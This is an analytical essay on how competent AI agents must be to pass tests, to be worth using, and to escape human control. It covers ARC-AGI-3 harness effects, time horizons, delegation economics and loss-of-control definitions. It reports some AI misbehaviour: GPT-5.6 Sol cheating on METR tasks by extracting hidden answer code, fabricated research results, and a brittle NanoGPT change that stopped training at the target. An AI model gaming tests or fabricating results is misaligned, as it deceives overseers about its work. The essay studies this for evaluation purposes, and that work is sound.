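| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The middle scores come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, who also writes that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate fits how the score works, since many testers didn't finish every game and half of those who finished a level were slower than the median.

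### Whether recovery belongs to the model or the scaffold

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a second set of scores for the same model on the same games. The standard harness lets the model leave itself notes from one move to the next but doesn't keep its private reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its customers. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, summarising them instead of cutting off the oldest part.

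| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning the model did before each move hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs cost $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness.

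The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra can't have learned how to win from it. It lets Astra keep what it has worked out. A person who had to play with a notebook but no memory of her own thoughts would also do worse, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't understand the game. The ability to work out the rules therefore belongs to the model, but the scaffold can keep the model from making good use of it.

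The results for an earlier model support this reading. On the public games, OpenAI found that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra reached 99.9% on the private games, which ARC Prize designed to be harder. With much the same help, the stronger model did far better. (The news site The Decoder covered OpenAI's result in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the private games. If the settings had tripled Sol's 7.8% there as well, it would have scored about 22%.)

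The 99.9% score is the relevant one for finding the least competence an agent needs, because that minimum depends on the best available scaffold. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but a regulator who relied on it in July would have estimated Sol's ability at a fraction of what it showed with two ordinary settings.

Some scaffolds supply the answers. In one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with and without it. The Duke team had developed the scaffold on a few public games, and its strategies didn't carry over to every other game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold with as much human know-how as possible built in, which scored 95.3% on the public games, and a general scaffold with memory and code tools, which scored 5.2%. On Russell and Norvig's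 definition, the designers deserve credit for most of the 95.3%.

Similarly, according to The Decoder, Chollet rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This distinction is harder to apply when an agent builds its own scaffold. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a sandbox in which it could write and run code. In a maze game, it wrote one program to navigate, another for combat, a third to predict how the guards moved, and a fourth to check those predictions against the screen. A human designer who put these programs into the scaffold would be supplying the answer. But Astra wrote them from its own observations, which is what Russell and Norvig ask of an autonomous agent.

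With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

Even so, a score of 99.9% doesn't mean that Astra can recover from every obstacle. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The games also never time out or return incomplete answers, so Astra could pass ARC-AGI-3 and still invent an appointment when the calendar server goes down.

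### How an obstacle stops being new

Once a test is public, developers can prepare models and scaffolds for it, and its obstacles stop being new. The earlier versions of ARC-AGI used coloured-grid puzzles, and ARC Prize believes that leading models trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked, until the real test contains few surprises.

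The same thing may have begun to happen with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, though his results can't show which data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

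A task can also stop being new to an agent without any training. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that a small Gemini Flash model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it was given notes that GPT-5.6 had made on the public games. It also used a third as many tokens. This is the vendor's own account, but the effect is what one would expect, since the games were no longer new to Gemini Flash and its scaffold once they had the notes.

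This is a problem for any floor defined by the best available scaffold. ARC Prize itself released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It works with any model, so the floor for the public games is close to zero. To measure recovery, an evaluator has to fix the model and the scaffold before choosing the obstacles.

The test therefore has to be renewed sooner each time. ARC-AGI-1 remained useful for about five years after its release in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 passed 90% on it within about a year and a half. Astra nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-3 in six months.

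Scores on a renewed test can't be compared with scores on the old one, which is the problem time horizons were meant to solve. Even scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed within weeks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. By the April revision, ARC Prize was using the median of those who finished, and Opus 4.6 had 0.50%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% although the baseline had become easier, so the baseline can't have been the only change.

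### What private games can and can't fix

ARC Prize guards against memorisation mainly by keeping most of its games hidden. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test developers' models, and 55 are fully private and used in its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them. ARC Prize says the hidden games make the test impossible to memorise. That is largely true of individual games, although semi-private testing sends each game to the developer's servers, and ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks.

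Even though some of the games are private, any developer can see from the 25 public ones that the test consists of turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid with rules to discover, and can train a model on thousands of imitations. A high score on the private games then shows that the model can handle new puzzles of a familiar kind, which is a real ability but weak evidence of how it would handle a new tax form or an unhelpful clerk. To get better evidence, an evaluator would have to keep the genre secret too, and could use each genre only a few times.

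Private games make it possible to renew the test, and renewal isn't very expensive. ARC Prize paid testers $115 to $140 per session. Paying its 486 testers for one session each would have cost $56,000 to $68,000 before bonuses, about as much as two or three runs of Astra on the standard harness. Building the games costs more, since ARC Prize had to set up its own game studio.

A regulator could then set a fixed testing procedure instead of a fixed passing score. For example, an agent might pass if it completes games made after its development ended, using no more actions than the median member of the public who completed them. New people would take each new test, so the human comparison would provide some continuity if the games stayed about equally hard for people.

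Old models could provide a second link between years. If a 2026 model scored 60% on the 2026 games and 30% on the 2028 games, the new games would be harder for AI, and the regulator could adjust for the difference. The old model couldn't have trained on games that didn't exist yet. But its developer would have to keep it running unchanged for years, with its original scaffold, and companies regularly withdraw old models.

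## Whether the four tests pick out the same models

Putting every new model through all four tests would be slow and expensive. One test would be enough if a single general ability lay behind success on all of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rests on an idea of this kind. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and has set the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. In the notation of METR's curve, with $m$ now standing for the index value,

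$$\ln \frac{p_i(m)}{1 - p_i(m)} = a_i\,(m - b_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's success rate on test $i$, $b_i$ is the index value at which it reaches 50%, and $a_i$ is how steeply success rises with ability. The competence floor for test $i$ at success rate $r$ is then

$$F(T_i, r) = b_i + \frac{1}{a_i} \ln \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If this held perfectly for all four tests, they would all rank the models in the same order, since the models differ only in $m$. The floors would still differ, because each test has its own $a$ and $b$. For example, if success on long tasks reached 50% at an index value of 150 and recovery from new obstacles reached 50% at 164, a model would pass the first test about a year before any model passed the second, because the best index value rises by about 14 points a year. Even with a perfect general factor, a regulator would therefore have four floors, plus a fixed rule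 for converting one into another.

### Index points and time horizons

The best evidence for such an exchange rate links the index to METR's time horizons. Naam's rule of five points per doubling refers to the 80% horizon. Epoch gives the same figure, but as a rough correspondence when the index launched, and doesn't name a success rate. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, Epoch's comparison used the 50% horizon.

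The difference matters because the two horizons haven't grown at the same rate. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 2 hours to about 12, or about 2.6 doublings, while the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to about an hour, or 1.7 doublings. The comparison is rough, because o3's 80% horizon comes from METR's older task suite. But it suggests that the same rise in the index came with about one and a half times as many doublings at 50% as at 80%, so five points per doubling is probably not right for both.

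Growth rates provide another check on the figure of five index points per doubling of horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that rate horizons would double every 130 days. METR's doubling time since 2024 is shorter, at 89 days on its current suite (TH1.1) and 109 on the old one, which implies 3.4 and 4.2 points per doubling. The choice of figure hardly matters for two models with similar index values. For models 20 points apart, five points per doubling implies a 16-fold difference in horizon, and 3.4 implies a 59-fold difference.

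The number of index points per doubling of the horizon may also change over time. Epoch AI reports that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in horizons by 40% that October. If this rate were fixed, the two percentages would be equal. Taken at face value, they mean that a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about a third more index points after 2024 than before.

Still, the fit is close. *abstatisticalconsulting* compared METR's horizons with the version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, and found an $R^2$ above 0.99 for the 50% horizon and a somewhat looser relationship at 80%. It used this fit to predict that Claude Opus 4.7 would have a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours. METR's results page listed Opus 4.7 as unmeasured, so the prediction is untested. I would put less weight on the $R^2$ than its size suggests,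 because any two quantities that rise steadily from one release to the next will correlate strongly.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, and that developers and benchmarks influence each other. He argues that if the index and the horizons both sped up in 2024, a shared flaw in measurement could explain it, so neither trend corroborates the other. His objection casts more doubt on the distances between models than on their order.

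### How often benchmarks agree on the order

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation will rank two random models in the same order around 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

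77% is probably too optimistic for a competence floor. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, and Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates show higher correlations for this reason. Models near a pass mark usually come out within months of each other, and their order is the least certain. The benchmarks also have scores between 0 and 1 that anyone can compute, so their agreement is weak evidence about work that people have to judge.

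### The same order at different levels

Two tests can rank models in the same order but differ on which one passes first. This happened when METR (2026) replaced its first task suite with TH1.1. The seven models in its comparison that have a 50% horizon on both suites kept the same order, but their horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a working agent needs a two-hour horizon, the first model to qualify is GPT-5 (138 minutes), from August 2025, on the old suite and o3 (121 minutes), from April 2025, on the new one. The two suites share 155 tasks, so this was a fairly mild change of test.

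Changing the kind of work moves the level much further. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, maths contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that could do 100-minute software tasks could do computer tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. The dental agent would face the software floor if it reached the calendar through a software tool, and something closer to the computer-use floor if it had to click through the practice's website.

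A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, METR's figure since 2023, the first model to do hour-long computer tasks would arrive 23 to 29 months after the first to do hour-long software tasks. METR calls the individual results noisy, and the gap may have narrowed since mid-2025. But METR found similar exponential trends across domains, as one would expect if a common ability improved in every domain from a different starting point.

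A model's time horizon can be much shorter for simple physical work than for software. Kwa estimates, in a note for METR, that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, while its horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours. Conversely, Epoch AI points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

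Success on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance software jobs, has no link to a job's price. If success doesn't fall as the price rises, the slope $\beta$ in METR's curve is zero and the formula for the horizon has no solution, so a model has no "horizon in dollars". This disagreement is about the order of the tasks, and the models could still rank the same on SWE-Lancer as on METR's suite. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general ability and stronger evidence against converting one measure of difficulty into another.

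### GPT-5.6 Sol on the four tests

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, is a useful case because evaluators have examined it in several ways.

| Test | Published results | Apparently unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 50% horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating | A robust horizon at any success rate |
| Real and open-ended work | One attempt at an unpublished research question, which went much like the rejected attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 | Success rate on real tasks |
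| No supervision | None on real tasks | Share of tasks finished acceptably with nobody stepping in |
| New obstacles | ARC-AGI-3: 7.8% on the standard harness; on the public games, 13.3% or 38.3% depending on two settings | Performance with broken tools |

METR (2026) got the 11.3-hour estimate by its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR used Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, rather than any of these figures, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so METR's conclusion depended on different tests agreeing.

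Under one way of treating cheating, Sol scores 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored about 16 times as high as Opus 4.6. Under either of the other two ways of treating cheating, Sol is ahead on both tests, so whether the tests agree even on the order of these two models depends on how cheating is scored.

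The second row has little data because OpenAI breaks down its researchers' tasks by month and type of work, not by model. For the third row, METR's runs have no human help, but a program scores them. It is doubtful that a person could accept Sol's work without checking it. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". An invented result looks like a success until somebody checks it, so an agent that invents results could look independent for quite a while.

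If the pass marks were an eight-hour time horizon at 50% success and half the available score on ARC-AGI-3, Sol would pass the time-horizon test on all three of METR's estimates, though the interval around the lowest extends below eight hours. It would fail ARC-AGI-3 on every published score. Nobody can say whether it would pass the other two tests.

### A floor or a slope

A single task often has something like a real floor. On most of METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon, for example, the model either always succeeded or always failed. If every task had a perfectly sharp floor, an agent's success rate would be the share of tasks whose floors lie below its competence, and $F(T, r)$ would be a percentile of those floors, the median at $r$ = 50% and the 80th percentile at $r$ = 80%. A population of tasks has a sharp floor only if the floors of the individual tasks are close together.

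The four tests don't pick out the same models on METR's tasks. If the slope $\beta$ of a model's success curve stays fixed, each doubling of the horizon adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length. Going from 20% to 80% success requires an increase of $2 \ln 4 \approx 2.77$ in the log-odds, or about five doublings at GPT-5's slope of 0.56. At 131 days per doubling, that takes about 21 months, and at no point does a model suddenly become a working agent. At Claude Opus 4.6's flatter slope, it takes about 32 months.

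ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a floor. On the standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September, so doubling the pass mark from 30% to 60% would have delayed the first pass by less than two months. Scores rose this quickly partly because the formula squares efficiency. An agent that goes from four times as many actions as a person to twice as many raises its score on a level from 6% to 25%. Developers' preparation for the format may account for more of the rise.

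A law can still set a limit even though there is no natural floor. Speed limits work, although a car at 51 miles per hour is barely more dangerous than one at 49, because a mile per hour means the same thing every year. Scales of AI competence are less stable. Epoch refits its whole index as new results arrive and may revisit its two calibration points, so the meaning of a 150-point limit could change while the law stayed the same.

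OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that looks more physical: perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, have almost the same perplexity. On TH1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of under four minutes, while GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.2, has a horizon of 214 minutes. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 with a little room to spare would also have allowed agents with horizons about 60 times as long.

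A rule could instead compare each new model with a named reference model on the same tasks, under the same scoring rules. The tests would then need to agree only on the order of the models, which they do much more reliably than they agree on level. The legislator would still have to choose the reference model by judging which agents are useful or dangerous enough to matter. The rule would also need a margin, because two tests are most likely to disagree about whether a model ranks above or below the reference when the two models are close.

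## How competent an agent must be to be worth using

A person deciding whether to hand a task to an agent has to compare the cost of doing it herself with the cost of delegating it. The cost of delegating depends on the agent's price, its success rate, the cost of checking its work and the damage a bad result does. The economic floor for a kind of work is the competence at which delegating becomes cheaper.

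### Two break-even rules

Suppose a task takes $100 of a person's time. An agent attempts it for $2, and the person spends $10 of her time checking the result. She notices every failure and redoes the whole task. If the agent succeeds half the time, 100 tasks cost $200 for the agent, $1,000 for checking and $5,000 for redoing the 50 failures. The total is $6,200, compared with $10,000 if she did all the tasks herself. If the agent succeeds only 5 times in 100, the total is $10,700, and she would have done better without it.

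In general, let $H$ be the cost of a person doing the task, $A$ the agent's cost, $V$ the cost of checking and $p$ the agent's success rate. Delegating costs $A + V$ every time, and $H$ again whenever the agent fails, so it pays when

$$A + V + (1-p)H < H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{A+V}{H}$$

With the figures above, the agent has to succeed more than 12% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody checks, and that each failure causes a loss $L$ later. Delegating pays when

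$$A + (1-p)L < H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1 - \frac{H-A}{L}$$

If a failure sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account and costs $5,000, the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. At 95%, delegating 100 payments would save $9,800 of labour but lose $25,000 to failures. The same agent doing the same task can be worth using at a lower success rate if somebody catches the failures in time.

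### Checks that miss failures

Most real checks catch some failures and miss others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker can do a task herself, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result with as much effort as she likes, with diminishing returns to extra effort. If a check catches a share $\phi$ of failures, and the worker's own attempts always succeed, their model reduces to

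$$p > 1 - \frac{H - A - V}{\phi H + (1-\phi)L}$$

With the example's costs, including the $10 check and the $5,000 loss, the required success rate rises steeply as the check gets worse.

| Failures that the check catches | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 99% | 41% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 97% |

A check that misses one failure in ten is therefore much closer to no check than to a perfect one, at least when a missed failure costs 50 times as much as the task.

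*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test built from real work in 44 occupations, gives some idea of how long checking takes. Professionals compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, and the tasks took an expert seven hours on average, so judging the work took at least a seventh as long as doing it. Pairs of experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. This suggests that one expert's check is quite fallible, though disagreeing about which of two reports is better isn't the same as missing an error.

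Automated checks have the same problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* describes a 2026 experiment on difficult financial questions, in which the system released an AI's answer only if a verifier scored it highly enough. With a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the released answers were wrong. Allowing a second round of revision raised the share of questions that the AI handled from 31.71% to 62.87%, but also raised the error rate to 14.44%. With a threshold of 1.00, the error rate was 1.48% even with ten rounds. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, an error rate of 13.46% costs an average of $673 per released answer, and a rate of 1.48% costs $74. If each answer saves $98 of labour, only the threshold of 1.00 is worth using.

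A firm also has to find out whether its agent is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, it would need 149 successes in a row, and somebody would have to check each one carefully.

### Why the economic floor is a range

Both rules leave out some costs and savings. For example, a user can ask an agent that fails to try again, and Patwardhan and colleagues analyse a routine in which an expert does this several times before doing the work herself. With the $100 task and a 50% success rate, allowing a second attempt cuts the expected cost from $62 to $43 if the attempts are independent, but raises it to $68 if the agent always fails the same tasks. Repeated runs on the same METR task mostly had the same outcome, so retrying probably saves less than it would if attempts were independent.

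People also make mistakes, which lowers the success rate an agent needs to be worth using. If a person would make the same $5,000 mistake on 2% of payments, the agent needs a success rate of only 96%. Ho (2025) reports in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that METR's human testers finished only about half of the hour-long tasks in its original study, partly because METR's pay scheme encouraged them to give up early.

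Ho tried to explain why agents that could do hour-long software tasks had not automated email, when most emails take minutes to write. Besides reliability and the difference between software and other work, he blames missing context. An agent may not have been told what two colleagues agreed over lunch, or how warmly the writer wants to answer. Explaining this takes time, which counts toward the total time spent delegating. If the woman with the dental appointment could write her message in four minutes, and needs two minutes to explain it and one and a half to check the result, her agent must succeed about 88% of the time to save her time, even though she catches every failure. An agent can therefore need a higher success rate on a small, easy task than on a large one.

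The two rules require very different levels of competence. If the cost ratios in the example hold for tasks of any length, METR's fitted curve implies that GPT-5 would be worth using on tasks of up to about 26 hours when the user catches every failure, but only up to about one minute when nobody does. These lengths are more than ten doublings apart, or three to four years of progress at recent rates. They are rough, because METR has little data on such low and high success rates, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

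The economic floor therefore depends largely on how easily people can check the work. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI first found a market in chatbots and image generation because users can judge the results almost at a glance. As agents take on longer work, checking gets harder, because mistakes take longer to show and few people have the expertise to spot them. METR's Thomas Kwa similarly argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

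The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose that an unnoticed failure costs a worker $200 in trouble with her boss and costs her firm $5,000. If the agent succeeds 85% of the time, checking is cheaper for her, at $27 per task compared with $32. If it succeeds 95% of the time, not checking is cheaper for her, at $12 compared with $17. The better agent then leaves the firm worse off, because unnoticed failures cost it an average of $250 per task, when she could have done the work by hand for $100. Huang and colleagues find such abrupt switches from checking to not checking in their general model, and show that better AI can lower the value of some workers to the institution that employs them.

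### The expenditure horizon

Break-even rules suit tasks that either succeed or fail. In other work, such as making a program faster, each extra dollar buys a bit more progress. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If $G_a(x)$ and $G_h(x)$ are the improvements that an agent and a person produce with a budget of $x$, the horizon is the budget $X$ at which

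$$G_a(X) = G_h(X)$$

Below $X$ the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does.

The curves cross because agents' progress slows sooner than people's. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and more money doesn't make it taller, so a second run mostly finds the same ones. If an agent's returns fell no faster than people's, the curves might never cross, and the horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

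METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight specialised chips. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 142 hours and together gave a 9.8% speed-up. It also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other improvements, and raised its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

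Six models then worked alone, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero because their apparent progress disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons of at least $600, and the highest was $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. In this kind of work, the economic floor for an agent working alone seems to lie between GPT-5 and the next OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.2, at least with METR's scaffold.

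The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress, as METR's own check shows.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the two models swap places. METR's main estimate may well be too low because it leaves out most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. A higher price would lengthen the horizons.

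But checking an agent's work adds to the cost of using it. METR's budget covers the agent and its experiments, but apparently not the work of checking which improvements were real. METR reran each claimed solution more than 40 times, and the contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by hand. He judged that about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge. Counting only those portions would shorten their horizons to very roughly $2,000 and $1,200. He rejected some changes as brittle, including one that let training run past its schedule and stopped it once it hit the target.

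A buyer also shouldn't spend up to the horizon, because at that point the agent saves nothing. Suppose an agent delivers a 1% speed-up for its first $500 and no further speed-up after that. Its horizon is $2,500, but the buyer should stop at $500 and pay people to do the rest, saving $2,000.

METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the contest, so horizons of a few thousand dollars are small by comparison. The trial only covered agents working alone, but people using agents might do better than either agents or people alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all released by the end of July. By November 2026, the results were two generations behind the best models.

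### More code, fewer finished products

Studies of agents in ordinary use include drawbacks that trials leave out, though they can't control who uses the agents or for what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to merge twice as many of them within a year.

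The number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with the output of coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase, of which about 12% came at once and the rest built up with use. Two other methods gave gains of around 15%, one of them not statistically significant. Because the company gave developers unlimited AI use and had many new projects, He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

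Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At METR's $150 an hour, $856 buys less than six hours of a developer's time, so even a modest gain would cover it. The larger burden fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company therefore moved some of its code from work that people check towards work that nobody checks, where the break-even rules require a far higher success rate from an agent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses slow damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

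*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but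 published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing launches. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production with equal weights, output $Y$ then depends on the amount of code $x$ and human effort $h$ as

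$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. An agent that passes every coding test can therefore add little to finished output until it also does the reviewing and launching.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may be where agents help most.

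Company finances show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%, although 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. About 20% said that running costs had limited their use of AI. These figures come from respondents' opinions rather than company accounts, and profits may lag behind adoption, as they did with computers from the 1970s to the 1990s.

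### Whether early use shows an early floor

People paid for agents long before any model passed a demanding test, which could suggest that agents were already competent enough to be worth using. GPT-5 had an expenditure horizon of zero on NanoGPT, yet programmers used it for plenty of other work in 2025. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents that often fail. The first break-even rule explains why using such agents can make sense. A programmer who can run a test in seconds needs the agent to succeed only occasionally, so the economic floor for such work may have been quite low, and agents may have reached it early.

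But people may use a tool for reasons other than net benefit. The developers whom He and colleagues studied paid nothing for their AI use, and their company had set a public target for output. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, fired engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Users also misjudge their own gains. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Some of the burden also falls on other people, such as the reviewers who had twice as much to read.

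For programming work that is easy to check, the objection still seems mostly right. The METR trial used tools from early 2025. A 30% rise in releases is a real gain in finished work, though far smaller than the rise in commits. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's report of merging eight times as much code per day implies that agents make its researchers more than twice as productive. The size of the net benefit after checking remains uncertain, but agents probably didn't need to be nearly as competent as the best models of late 2026 to provide one.

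The same inference fails for work nobody checks. Users who don't see an agent's failures have no reason to stop using it, so an agent with a 90% success rate and one with 99% could be equally popular for months. It would then be impossible to tell from sales figures whether either had reached the 98% that the payments example requires.

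## How competent an agent must be to escape human control

When an agent fixes code or books appointments, people give it passwords, restart it when it crashes and pay for its computing power. An agent that escaped human control would have to manage without that help while people tried to shut it down. The competence it needs therefore depends on what counts as escaping and on how hard people try to stop it.

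### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found that they differ widely. Some require an AI system more intelligent than people, while Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, the bill would cover an agent that tidies a folder nobody asked it to touch, so an agent would need almost no competence to meet the definition. If loss of control requires superintelligence, probably no existing model is competent enough.

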